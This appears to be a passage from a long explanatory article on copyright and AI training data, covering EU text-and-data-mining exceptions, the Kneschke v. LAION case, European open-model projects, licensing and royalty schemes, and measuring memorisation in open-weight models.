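Shen and colleagues describe a "specification gap", in which the law often asks for information that cannot serve its stated purpose. Someone who wants to know whether her book or medical history was in the data needs to be able to ask about that item and get a yes or a no. They call this "membership access" and found no policy that requires it. The public weights are a poor substitute, because a model may have trained on a passage and never reproduce it. Publishing the data solves the problem for people who can search it, and this is the strongest argument for full openness in the style of Apertus. However, a search for an exact sentence will not find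 a paraphrase or a translation.

The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring a disclosure and ensuring it is true. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI disclosures will be harder to police because few officials have the expertise and omissions are hard to detect. Researchers with the weights can sometimes test whether a developer used a dataset it listed, but they can hardly test for one it left out, since they wouldn't know what to look for.

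Readers also have to trust that Apertus's spreadsheet is complete unless they repeat the training. The team estimates that pre-training alone used about five gigawatt-hours of electricity for the first version. It has published saved stages of the training run, so a well-equipped sceptic could repeat at least part of it.

The impact gap is the difference between publishing information and changing what companies do. After American food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company runs little risk by declaring too much. Google's "may include" wording similarly guards against any complaint without helping anyone make one. Shen and colleagues expect few consumers to read detailed disclosures, and would rather see the law help journalists, researchers and non-profit groups interpret them, as the AI Accountability Lab already does. They also want a standard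 format and one agency with enough money to enforce the rules. Their case rests on legal analysis and experience with other kinds of labels. Nobody has yet measured how data disclosure affects AI developers, although the EU's 80 summaries now make that possible.

Disclosure also puts pressure on companies only if customers can go elsewhere. Shen and colleagues suspect that every model that writes news well may have learned from copyrighted journalism, which would leave customers who object with no alternative. Apertus is now an alternative for some purposes, such as translation and work with government documents. Customers who need the most capable coding model still have to choose among developers who disclose very little, and most of these customers will keep choosing by capability and price.

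## May a research body use more data if it gives the model away?

The Apertus team lost 8% of its English data by honouring website owners' opt-outs. A university in the EU could argue that it doesn't have to honour them, because European copyright law lets research bodies mine works even when the owners object. But that permission covers only scientific research, and a model that any company may build into a product seems to go beyond that. Publicly funded teams in Europe therefore have to work out whether giving a model away strengthens or weakens their claim to the data.

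### Two exceptions for mining

The rules come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), a copyright law that member states then wrote into their own statutes. It defines text and data mining as the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns or correlations. Article 3 contains an exception for researchers, and Article 4 contains a general one.

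| | Research exception (Article 3) | General exception (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, and heritage institutions such as libraries and museums | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Access | Lawful access required | Lawful access required |
| Opt-outs | Do not bind | Bind if the owner makes them properly, for instance in machine-readable form online |
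| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Can be enforced |
| Keeping the copies | For scientific research, including checking results, in secure storage | For as long as the mining requires |
| Computer programs | Not covered | Covered |

The contract rule can matter as much as the opt-out rule. If a publisher's subscription terms forbid mining, a university that subscribes may mine the archive anyway, while a company with the same subscription has to obey the terms. Article 3 doesn't mention the rights in computer programs, though, so a university that trains on source code apparently has to rely on the general exception in Article 4 for the code.

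A research organisation is a university, an institute or another body whose main goal is research, or teaching combined with research. It must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. Companies may still be partners, because legislators wanted universities to work with business.

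Rights holders receive no compensation under either exception. The legislators explained in recital 17 that an exception "limited to entities carrying out scientific research" could do only minimal harm. They wrote this in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and neither article mentions releasing models.

### Kneschke against LAION

The leading case on openness and research concerns a dataset. LAION, a German non-profit association whose image collections also supplied some of Apertus's pictures, published a free list of almost six billion pictures found on the web. To build it, LAION's software downloaded each picture, checked whether it matched its description, and if so recorded its web address and description. The list does not contain the pictures.

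In 2021 the software downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website, whose terms prohibited automated programs. Kneschke sued over the download, but the Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024, and the Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025. Later that month, he confirmed that he was taking the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Preiss, 2025, *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals*).

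That court heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy under copyright law, so the remaining question was whether an exception covered it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not mined anything, because its software examined one picture and one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the process a model example of data mining. According to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), the court will announce its decision on 17 December 2026. The decision may not end the case, because Koch's court has to refer any open question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice.

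### How free publication helped LAION

German law lets a body with non-commercial purposes use the research exception. The Regional Court decided that making a dataset to give away is non-commercial, however others later use it, according to a headnote in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), which translates the judgment.

The appeal judges said it made no difference that commercial developers could use the dataset, because no private company had a decisive influence over LAION (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, press release). As Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* summarises the ruling, an open-source approach by its nature gives access to everyone, including companies. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026) adds that the judges saw no evidence that any company had privileged access.

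Publishing the dataset therefore helped LAION show that it had not done the work for a particular business, but publication did not make the work research. The judges treated the work as research because LAION's method was systematic, could be checked by others and aimed at gaining knowledge later.

A university with an open model can rely on the case only to a limited extent, partly because LAION won on Article 4 as well. The agency had written its ban in ordinary prose, and the judges found no proof that software could interpret such a ban in 2021. An ordinary company would also have won on that ground, so the Federal Court could uphold the result without deciding what counts as research. Language models can now read website terms easily, so a developer who ignored the same notice today would have a much weaker excuse.

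The other limitation is that only the dataset was at issue, as Koch stressed, not any model trained on it. LAION's dataset lists web addresses and captions, while a model can retain passages of its training data, and people use it as a finished tool. The appeal judges regarded training on the dataset as applied research, which helps a university that trains a model, but they did not have to consider a model that a university had released to businesses.

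### What eight interviews found

For *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) asked people who build public models how they handle the two exceptions. Drabczyk works for Centrum Cyfrowe, a Polish foundation, and Tarkowski for Open Future, a think tank. They held eight interviews with technical leads, principal investigators, and legal or data experts from seven initiatives. Six of the initiatives build language models, and the seventh is collecting publications on climate change.

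Two of the model builders do not rely on the exceptions. Pleias, a French company, trains only on openly licensed text, and GPT-NL, a Dutch project that sells commercial licences, uses open and licensed text. The other five are in the table.

| Project | Exception it relies on | Does it honour opt-outs? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLLUM (Poland) | General | Yes | Businesses are meant to use the model |
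| SOOFI (Germany) | Research at first, then general | Yes | Doubt about whether research covers a model open to commercial use |
| OpenEuroLLM (European consortium) | Research | Yes, by choice | Caution, though the funding also requires commercial use |
| Climate publications | Research | Yes, by choice | Reputation, and fear that someone would dispute its research status |
| GAMS (Slovenia) | Research | Not stated | Regards its training as research |

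Drabczyk and Tarkowski write that all but one of the projects that rely on the exceptions chose Article 4, but their profiles clearly show only PLLUM and SOOFI moving from the research exception to Article 4. Four of the five projects honour opt-outs, however, so most gave up the research exception's main advantage, whether or not they still rely on it.

Polish public research institutions built PLLUM for the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Every partner could have used Article 3, but they chose Article 4 because the model was meant for civil servants and businesses of all sizes. SOOFI, which Germany's economics ministry funds and the German AI Association leads, began under Article 3 but moved away from it because of the same concern about who would use the model. It plans to release its models under a permissive licence, probably Apache 2.0 or MIT.

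OpenEuroLLM is harder to classify. Its funding comes from Digital Europe, an EU programme that requires models to be open to commercial use. The consortium assumes that Article 3 covers its training, yet it removed sites from its older web data if their robots.txt files had refused crawlers. An unnamed interviewee in the study described a Digital Europe project that follows Article 4 because of the funding condition. That sounds like OpenEuroLLM, so people in the consortium may disagree about which exception they are using.

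The caution has drawbacks. Some website owners put their objections only in the terms of use, and one interviewee said that filtering out every written objection would take a significant part of the whole project's computing budget. Several interviewees also believed that Article 4 would require them to delete their data when the project ended, although the directive lets them keep copies for as long as the mining requires, which might include later rounds of training.

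### How much can eight interviews prove?

Drabczyk and Tarkowski are open about wanting reform. They write that their work gives policymakers "data and arguments to defend the scope of Article 3". They chose the interviewees themselves, mostly from projects committed to openness, and did not interview publishers or photographers. Their statement that research institutions run all the projects is doubtful, since they describe Pleias as a company.

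Europe has few public language-model projects, so seven initiatives are a larger share of the field than they might seem. The interviews are good evidence of what these teams decided and feared, but they are poor evidence about the law and do not measure how much the missing data would have improved the models. Drabczyk and Tarkowski think that developers often misunderstand both exceptions. If so, better advice would solve some of the problem.

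### Were the teams right to worry?

Some research bodies have less to fear from the directive than they thought. Whether a body counts as a research organisation depends on its goals, what it does with its profits, and whether a company that controls it gets special access to its results. A university that meets these tests still meets them if someone unconnected to it later sells something built on its model. The Hamburg judges reasoned in the same way about LAION's dataset.

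The harder condition is that the copying must be for scientific research. One interviewee said "purpose matters", and a ministry that orders a model for its civil servants is buying a public service as much as funding a study. Stephen Wyber, who works for an international federation of libraries, explains in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* (September 2026) that EU legislators have never defined scientific research. The closest they have come is a passage in the Data Governance Act, a 2022 law on data sharing, that excludes research by a business to develop or improve its products. That passage would not obviously exclude a university consortium, but it makes SOOFI's caution look sensible because an industry association leads the project.

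The AI Act also requires a copyright policy that respects opt-outs. A university could answer that Article 4 of the Copyright Directive expressly leaves Article 3 intact, so opt-outs don't bind research that qualifies. But a university that signed the Code of Practice would commit to following robots.txt when it crawls the web, and would lose much of Article 3's benefit.

### Should the test be how the model is distributed?

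The interviewees wanted a broader rule, based on whether a developer distributes a model as closed or open rather than on whether a university or a company trained it. Scientific research would then include public-interest or open-source AI development funded by public grants, as long as the developer published the weights and code under open licences. The interviewees suggested using the AI Act's definition of open source.

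The best argument for allowing this is that the present rules can reward secrecy. A university that trains a model and keeps it in its own laboratory can rely on Article 3 with little worry. If it shares the model with every hospital and small business in the country, the public gains more, but the university's lawyers start to doubt that the exception applies. EU funders make the problem worse by requiring that businesses be able to use the result. A rule that took distribution into account would remove the conflict between the grant agreement and the copyright advice.

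Meta's Muse Spark Open would probably fail here too because of its commercial limits, but Muse Glimmer, which has a permissive licence, might pass if Meta also published the code. If distribution were the only test, Meta could then train Glimmer on the websites of newspapers that had opted out. For the price of one ordinary subscription, it could also mine the whole of a newspaper archive whose terms forbid mining, because those terms would be unenforceable.

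Meta could also keep the archive for further research. The proposal, as the interviewees described it, would not stop the company from using the same copies to train a closed model. A legislator could add a rule against this, but it would be difficult to enforce.

If legislators made public grants a strict condition, the rule would exclude Meta, but it would again depend on who was training the model and with whose money, which the interviewees wanted to move away from. It could also exclude a volunteer group that publishes everything but has no grant, and admit a company that wins one. Distribution is an attractive test because it is simple, but it loses that simplicity once legislators have to exclude companies they did not mean to cover.

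### The publisher's objection

Rights holders have a stronger objection, which applies even if every developer is a university. Suppose a regional newspaper opts out through robots.txt because it hopes to sell licences to AI companies. A university trains a model on its articles under Article 3 and publishes the model under Apache 2.0. A company then downloads the model and sells a service that writes local news. The newspaper's opt-out would have bound the company if it had trained the model itself, but the company copied none of the articles for training. American rights holders warned the Copyright Office about this kind of "data laundering", which can happen without anyone planning it.

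The legislators' reason for denying compensation also fails here. They expected little harm because only researchers would benefit from the exception. When the model is released to everyone, the harm depends on how people use it and grows with the model's success. A model good enough for businesses to rely on, as PLLUM's developers hoped theirs would be, might do the newspaper a good deal of damage.

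European copyright exceptions must also pass the "three-step test". They may apply only in special cases, and must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians from inside and outside the EU, has noted doubts about whether the mining exceptions can meet this test when developers use them for generative AI. It also objects that the exceptions provide no payment and leave it to owners to opt out.

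An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has since taken the opposite view. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, on a dispute between a Hungarian press publisher and Google, Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway and concluded that the three-step test did not call for a different reading of the mining exception. The judges need not follow him. His view also does not settle what happens to a newspaper whose opt-out has no effect, because the case concerned Article 4, which lets owners opt out.

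Supporters of the universities can reply that opt-outs protect owners little anyway. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* calls them "hypothetical protection at best", partly because most large developers operate outside the EU. If the newspaper would never have sold a licence, it loses little when a university ignores its notice. That may be true of most websites today, but it is a weak reason to change the law, since European legislators are trying to make opt-outs work and some owners opt out because they don't want to take part at any price.

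A better reply is that newspapers, publishers and broadcasters hold much of the good modern text in small languages such as Slovenian and Polish, and a model that leaves it out will be worse in ways that matter to their speakers. One interviewee thought OpenEuroLLM "basically doomed for a long time" because it could not get enough national data. Yet the Slovenian GAMS team got some of that data by asking. After two years of talks, the National Library agreed in June 2026 to make its digitised collection, including works still in copyright, available for developing language models. In return, the library receives the datasets made from its collection and can offer them to other researchers. The Slovenian Press Agency also supplied material in exchange for technical help. In Poland, a dedicated team signed licences with publishers, which produced a small but valuable part of PLLUM's data. Such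 agreements are slow and cannot supply text on the scale of the web, but the owners keep the right to refuse.

### The narrower recommendation

Drabczyk and Tarkowski did not adopt the interviewees' proposal in full. They recommend that EU law state explicitly that training AI is a form of text and data mining under both articles, and that a research or heritage institution can still rely on Article 3 if it publishes weights and documentation under an open licence. They believe the law already allows this. Under their version, Meta would gain nothing by releasing a model, because it would still not be a research organisation.

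This is much safer than a test based on distribution, and it fits the Hamburg rulings, but it does not answer the newspaper's objection. It also opens a gap in the directive's safeguard against company control. The definition excludes a body if a company has decisive influence over it and gets its results on preferential terms. Suppose a company finances an institute, chooses its board, and has it train a model, which the institute releases to everyone on the same day. The company has influence but no preferential access, so the definition would not exclude the institute. Recital 12 is somewhat stricter because it refers to influence that could result in preferential access, but a recital only guides interpretation. If legislators protect open release, they should exclude any body that a company controls, however it distributes its results.

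They could also separate the parts of Article 3 that the projects most need from the part that worries publishers. OpenEuroLLM already honours opt-outs, and Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that its legal doubts are greatest over keeping and sharing data. A related project, HPLT, had a budget of €6 million for cleaning web data and produced 50 terabytes of text in 200 languages. It is unclear whether HPLT may share that text with other researchers, so each team has to repeat some of the work. A research body that releases its model for commercial use could respect opt-outs, as most of the projects already do, and in return get a clear right to keep its data and share it securely with other researchers. Publishers would lose little, though universities would still lose whatever data the opt-outs remove.

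Drabczyk and Tarkowski ask for a right to share data for review and evaluation, but they do not tie it to opt-outs. Creative Commons went further in its October submission to the European Commission. It wants Article 3 clarified so that researchers may publish their mining datasets. This would help others repeat their work, but it would also give anyone access to copies of protected articles. Creative Commons also proposed a levy to support the open sources of information that developers use, without giving individual owners a right to payment.

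Scientists have their own reasons to be careful about tying Article 3 to AI models. ALLEA's *Statement on the Importance of the Text and Data Mining Exception* (2026), from a federation of 61 European academies, insists that scientific mining is different from training generative AI. A medical researcher who searches thousands of papers for links between a protein and a disease is not building a model, and neither is a historian who counts words in old newspapers. If publishers persuade legislators that Article 3 has become a way around their opt-outs, legislators might narrow it for everybody, and the medical researcher would have to ask for permission. ALLEA would rather widen the exception to unaffiliated scholars, citizen scientists and investigative journalists. It too wants the law to depend less on institutions, but it would base the exception on whether a person is doing genuine research,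 not on whether she publishes a model.

### What the 2026 copyright review includes

The European Commission is reviewing the directive this year and preparing a separate copyright initiative that covers AI. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, the review is not expected to reopen the directive's text. In the research part of the initiative, the Commission may clarify or harmonise an optional research exception from 2001 and may give scientists a right to publish their own papers alongside the publisher's version. Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules* also lists the right to publish among the options. These plans include neither the distribution test nor the narrower recommendation on open weights.

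The European Commission may still hear about both. On 29 September it opened a consultation, which it announced in *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, with copyright in scientific research as one of four themes. It accepted responses, including one from Creative Commons, until 3 November.

Data protection law could also supply a definition of scientific research. The Commission has proposed adding one to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, in its Digital Omnibus on Data package, and Wyber's article on the Kluwer Copyright Blog describes a wide range of amendments in the European Parliament. He expects judges to use the definition as a guide outside data protection law. If the final wording excludes work that leads to products, PLLUM's lawyers will have been right to choose Article 4, even though the debate was not about open models.

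## What if others make money from the released model?

Several of the European projects honoured opt-outs because businesses would be free to sell products built on their models. Companies had already built paid image generators on data from LAION, the German non-profit that Robert Kneschke sued over his photograph.

### From a free dataset to paid image generators

Christoph Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science at a German secondary school, started LAION with volunteers from an online chat group. Gulf News reported that he feared the effect on society if "one, two or three companies" controlled the technology. The volunteers searched web pages that the non-profit Common Crawl had collected, and recorded each picture's address and the text describing it. They had 3 million pairs of pictures and captions within a few weeks, 400 million after three months, and eventually more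 than 5 billion. *LAION Roars*, a short article on the project, puts the cost at roughly $10,000.

The collection served a real research purpose. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, its makers wanted to study how to build an image collection entirely by automated means, and hundreds of academic projects have used the result. Companies used it too, and the route to paid products had four stages:

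1. Common Crawl copied web pages and gave away the archive.
2. LAION drew picture addresses and captions from the archive and gave away the list.
3. Researchers at LMU Munich, a university, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on part of LAION's list, using computing power donated by the company Stability AI. Anyone could download the weights from August 2022.
4. Stability AI charged people to make pictures with the model on its own website, and other companies built paid products on the downloaded weights.

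Midjourney and Google also trained image generators partly on LAION's data, and neither published the weights. The Japan Times (2023) reported that lawsuits against Stability AI and Midjourney followed within months of their products' debut.

A photographer whose picture passed through all four stages would find it hard to say who had wronged her. Common Crawl and LAION gave their work away, and the university was doing research. Stability AI could answer that others had assembled the dataset, and a small firm that downloaded the weights never handled her photograph.

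### Is this data laundering?

The writer Andy Baio criticised "data laundering" in *AI Data Laundering* (2022), before American rights holders complained about it to the U.S. Copyright Office. He objected that researchers often publish the data they gather under an open licence, which shields the company that profits from it.

The funding behind Stable Diffusion gives his view some support. 404 Media reported that Stability AI had funded the development of LAION's largest collection, and Stability AI also supplied the computing power for training. A company that helps pay for the dataset and the training, then sells the result, is not very different from one that did the work itself.

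Common Crawl is harder to fit into this account. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, fifteen years before ChatGPT, and researchers have cited it in thousands of papers. Yet according to Law360, Microsoft told the U.S. Copyright Office that non-profits such as Common Crawl had made it possible to obtain the data needed to train ChatGPT.

People usually answer the laundering charge by saying that the law should judge each actor by its own use, as the U.S. Copyright Office would. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Office considers noncommercial research that does not let people reproduce protected works more likely to be fair use than commercial training that produces competing works. On this approach, Stability AI would have to justify its own conduct even if LAION acted lawfully.

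That reply is convincing for datasets. LAION's list contains only web addresses, so anyone who trains on it has to download the images again, and a court can examine that copying separately. The reply is much less convincing for weights. A company that downloads a finished model copies no images, unless the weights themselves count as copies, yet it may earn more from the images than the university that copied them.

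Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open models should meet the same legal and ethical standards as closed ones. He was a lawyer at Ai2, the institute that makes Olmicro, until January 2025. He would allow one exception, a safe harbour for genuine noncommercial research that meets strict conditions. This could protect a university that shares a model with other researchers. But if the university published the weights under a permissive licence, anyone could turn the protected research into a product, which would make it hard to keep the safe harbour narrow.

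### How developers earn from models they give away

The developer that releases a model can profit from it too. In July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business model. A court filing in *Kadrey*, unsealed in March 2025, showed that Meta takes a share of the revenue when companies that host Llama charge customers to use it, according to The Daily Star's *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* (2025).

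The public does not know which hosts pay Meta, or how much. On 29 April, Chhabria (2025) refused to keep Meta's AI revenue forecasts secret but let the company hide its partners' names. Ten copyright professors, including Atkinson, had already cited the hosting deals in their *Amicus Brief of Copyright Law Professors* (2025) as one known way for Meta to make money from Llama. In the *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers quote Meta as hoping "one day to recoup its significant investment" and respond that Meta is not a charity and made a calculated bet on very large profits.

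Meta was also preparing to sell more directly. At a conference on the day of Chhabria's order, it previewed a programming interface that would let developers use Llama through Meta (Huang, 2025, *Meta Plays Catch-Up, But Is It Working?*).

A developer can also earn money indirectly from a free model. NVIDIA publishes its Nemotron training datasets, which both SOOFI and OpenEuroLLM use, and sells the chips that such projects need. Amazon rents out computers that can run Ergo. A smaller company might publish one model and sell support for it, or charge for a better version. The price of a download is therefore a poor guide to whether the developer is making money from other people's work.

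Companies that sell access to a model have to measure its use in order to bill customers, so it is practical to take a percentage of what they earn. Meta took such a share through its hosting deals, and could in principle have passed some of it on to the people whose books it used.

However, a developer needs some leverage over the hosts. Llama's licence required the very largest companies to negotiate separate terms, which probably gave Meta leverage over some of them. Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, which Willison (2026) prefers to the "janky" Llama licences. Any host can sell access to Glimmer without paying Meta, which makes the model more open but removes income that Meta might have shared.

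### Who carries the copyright risk?

A company might sell a translation service built on a downloaded model. If the service reproduces a long passage from a novel, the novelist can sue the company, even though it did not train the model.

Many providers of closed models promise to cover customers whom rights holders sue over the model's output, usually on condition that the customers keep the provider's content filters on, according to the law firm Reed Smith. By contrast, permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, and the modified MIT licence of Kimi K3, typically disclaim all responsibility. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can also accidentally damage its filters.

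Llama 3's licence went further and protected Meta against legal claims. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, companies that built on the model had to cover Meta against other people's claims arising from their use of it, and they automatically lost their licence if they sued Meta for infringing their intellectual property through Llama. A publisher that used Llama in its own office would have had to stop using it if it sued Meta over its books.

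Even a permissive licence does not remove the risk. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January had permissive licences, and another 15% had no explicit licence (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). A permissive licence passes on whatever rights the developer has in the weights, but it does not cover the rights in the training data, which usually belong to other people. Those people can still bring claims, and the translation company has little chance of assessing them in advance because most developers do not disclose their training data.

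Disclosure would help, but Reed Smith warns that information about possibly unlicensed training could increase a company's risk. A company that reads about a pirated dataset and uses the model anyway may find it harder to claim later that it didn't know. This gives cautious businesses a reason to prefer developers who don't disclose their training data.

So far the danger to businesses that use these models is largely theoretical. Authors sued the developers of Llama, NeMo Megatron, MPT, OpenELM and XGen, but not the models' ordinary users. Still, the division of risk is hard to defend, because the developer chose the data and could have checked it, while the translation company could do neither. Releasing a model is therefore a reason for its developer to check more carefully that the copying was lawful, since nobody who downloads the model can do so.

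### Noncommercial licences

A developer that objects to others profiting can publish the weights for noncommercial use only. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, does this with a customised Creative Commons licence that also includes rules on acceptable use. The translation company would then have to buy permission or find another model.

Limiting a model to noncommercial use makes it much less open. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software does not allow a licence to discriminate between fields of use, so a noncommercial model does not meet it, and does not qualify for the AI Act's waiver either. The line between commercial and noncommercial use is also unclear. A newsroom that carries advertisements, or a hospital that charges some patients, might need a lawyer to find out whether it could use the model.

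Developers may also struggle to enforce the restriction. Chae and colleagues point out that courts may well decide that copyright does not protect weights, since it requires a human author. The developer would then have to rely on a contract, and American courts have been sceptical of online terms that people had no clear chance to notice. A developer can make people accept the terms before downloading, but someone who gets the file from a third party may never see them.

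The photographer and the novelist gain little from a noncommercial licence, even if it works. Fewer companies may compete with them, but the developer can still sell commercial licences, and the noncommercial licence doesn't require anyone who earns money from the model to share it.

### GPT-NL's paid licence

The Dutch project GPT-NL shares revenue with its data providers. The research organisation TNO built the model and offers it under two licences, a free one for research and a paid one for commercial use. Drabczyk and Tarkowski describe how the project agreed terms collectively with a group of Dutch data providers called the Content Board. Each provider gets a share of the revenue based on how much data it contributed and how much of that data the project used. If the providers' pool came to €1 million in a year, and one newspaper had supplied 3% of the licensed text used to train the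 model, a simple version of that rule would pay it €30,000.

The arrangement attracted providers and gave the project more high-quality text. It suits a newspaper that opted out of web crawling hoping to sell licences, because the newspaper decides whether to take part and earns more if the model succeeds.

The GPT-NL team used very little text from the open web, accepting only pages whose owners had explicitly released them under Creative Commons terms that require at most a credit. The team then checked by hand for mistakes, such as a licence that covered only a picture on the page. Most of the people whose work went into the model have therefore either joined the scheme or already given permission for reuse. A team that works this way has far less text than one that trains on the whole web, and businesses may not pay much for a weaker model.

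The main drawback is that a business cannot simply download the model and use it. GPT-NL has committed to releasing its code and data openly, though presumably not the publishers' articles. Even so, Drabczyk and Tarkowski rank its commitment to open source as the weakest of the projects they studied. Part of the reason is that the commercial licences are meant to pay for further development.

The team also assumed that Dutch competition law would not let a publicly funded model enter the market for free, because that would hinder competitors. Slovenia takes almost the opposite approach. Its research law requires the GAMS team to open-source publicly funded technology, and the team also considers this a moral obligation. Public funding can apparently be used to argue either for charging businesses or for giving them the model.

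### Share-alike terms and the missing encyclopedia

The GPT-NL team also left out Wikipedia, although they assumed that nobody would object to its use. Wikipedia's share-alike licence covers adaptations of its text, and lawyers disagree about whether a model trained on the text counts as an adaptation.

The licence would bind the model only if the developer needed it to copy the text and the trained model counted as an adaptation of that text. A developer who copies under fair use or a European mining exception does not need the licence, so its terms do not apply. If both conditions were true of GPT-NL, the team might have had to release the whole model under Wikipedia's licence. Any business could then have used it for free, and the paid licence that funds the newspapers' share would have collapsed.

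Leaving out Wikipedia significantly weakened the training data. The developers of Apertus also exclude share-alike material, while Meta trained its first two Llama models partly on Wikipedia and did not release them under a share-alike licence. So in practice, the share-alike terms that Wikipedia's editors chose to keep knowledge free have deterred the developers who took them most seriously.

New licences could remove the doubt by dealing with AI explicitly. In 2025 Grant Shanklin, Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed a "contextual copyleft" licence for software, which would extend the share-alike duty from code to any generative model trained on it, so the developer would have to open the model too. That duty would suit the Wikipedia editor better than a payment, because she gave her work away on the understanding that others would do the same.

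Unlike the other remedies, share-alike terms could make more models open, but they would burden businesses that want to keep their improvements private. The translation company, for example, might have to publish a version that it had spent a year adapting to legal contracts. Many share-alike software licences apply only when someone distributes the software. If a model licence worked the same way, the company could keep the model on its own computers, sell translations online, earn its €2 million and share nothing. Programmers wrote the Affero General Public License to address this problem with web services. It requires operators to offer the source code to people who use modified software over a network. A share-alike licence for models would need a similar clause to cover online services.

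Chae and colleagues describe another difficulty, deciding where the duty should stop. People can fine-tune a model, use its output, and train new models on that output. If the duty covered all of these, the company's customers would have to publish their translated contracts under a share-alike licence, and they would go elsewhere. Copyleft licences such as the GPL also forbid adding restrictions to derived works, so a developer could not bar later users from, say, designing weapons with the model.

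Share-alike terms can also prevent people from combining each other's work. Some copyleft licences, including certain versions of the GPL, are incompatible with each other, so if their terms followed data into a model, a developer might be unable to train one model on data released under two such licences. The novelist, who never offered her book under an open licence, would have no share-alike terms to enforce.

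### Payment when someone earns money

A legislator could instead leave the weights free and require payment from those who make money with them. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a version of this. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access, and rights holders could not refuse. In return, once developers commercialised their systems, they would owe royalties based on a share of their revenue. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, and a single body would collect the money and distribute it to rights holders. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented, preferring an exception for data mining with opt-outs.

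With payment timed this way, a university or volunteer group that publishes a model would not have to buy thousands of licences before training, and would owe nothing if it earned nothing. That largely answers the fear that licensing would leave only the richest companies able to train models.

The developer of a released model is often not the company that earns money from it. If only the developer owes royalties, neither the university, which has no revenue, nor the translation company, which did not train the model, pays anything. A large company could then finance a non-profit to train its models, as Stability AI helped finance the work behind Stable Diffusion, and sell the results without paying royalties.

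The alternative is to charge anyone who earns money from the model. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, the translation company would owe €20,000 a year. It could probably afford that, but it would also have to work out how much of its income came from the model rather than its staff, and small companies would have to spend time on paperwork. The model would still be free to download, but commercial use would no longer be free, even under a licence that promises royalty-free use.

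A cheaper option would be to charge only the companies that host models for paying customers. There are far fewer of them than downstream developers, they already meter use, and some have paid Meta a percentage for Llama. Researchers, newsrooms and people running a model at home would owe nothing. The levy would miss companies that run models on their own machines, and a host in another country might refuse to pay, but the weights would stay as open as they are now.

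Dividing the money fairly would be harder than collecting it. GPT-NL's developers can count what each member of its Content Board supplied. Nobody can do the same for an open-weight model whose developer lists its training data as "Undisclosed", so royalties would have to be based on a rougher measure, such as book sales or the number of registered works. A successful novelist might do well, while a photographer with no agent might receive almost nothing.

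The Indian proposal also takes away authors' right to refuse, which matters far more to those who do not want their work in a model at all than to those who mainly want to be paid. A legislator could combine royalties on commercial use with an opt-out, but developers would then have to find out before training which authors had opted out, a task the European projects already find difficult.

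## Are released weights copies of the training data?

A translation company that builds on a downloaded model handles the novels the developer trained on only if the weights contain them. In that case, the company copied the novels when it downloaded the weights. The developer would be in a worse position, because publishing the weights would have distributed the novels to everyone who downloaded the model. Customers of a hosted model receive part of a novel only when an answer repeats it.

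*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the possible legal consequences with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights that people downloaded 105,029 times from Hugging Face in May 2025. If the total since its release is a million, and the weights contain the first Harry Potter novel, Meta may have distributed a million infringing copies of the novel. The downloads would not multiply statutory damages, which American courts award per work, not per copy. But a court could also order Meta to stop distributing the model, or order the destruction of copies, as courts have done with pirated DVDs.

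### How researchers measure memorisation

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, separates memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights hold that piece in some form, and extraction occurs when the model reproduces it in its output. A model that recites a long passage without looking it up must have stored it, so extraction is strong evidence of memorisation. But a model may also have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

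A short match between a model's output and its training data is weak evidence that the model memorized the text. Any fluent model might write "at the end of the day", and a model can repeat a sentence from the prompt whether or not it was in the training data. Researchers therefore usually look for a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, that does not appear in the prompt.

In the standard test, a researcher takes 100 tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. This gives a yes or a no, although a model usually picks each token partly at random and may continue correctly on one attempt and not on the next. Cooper and colleagues instead calculated how likely the correct continuation was. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

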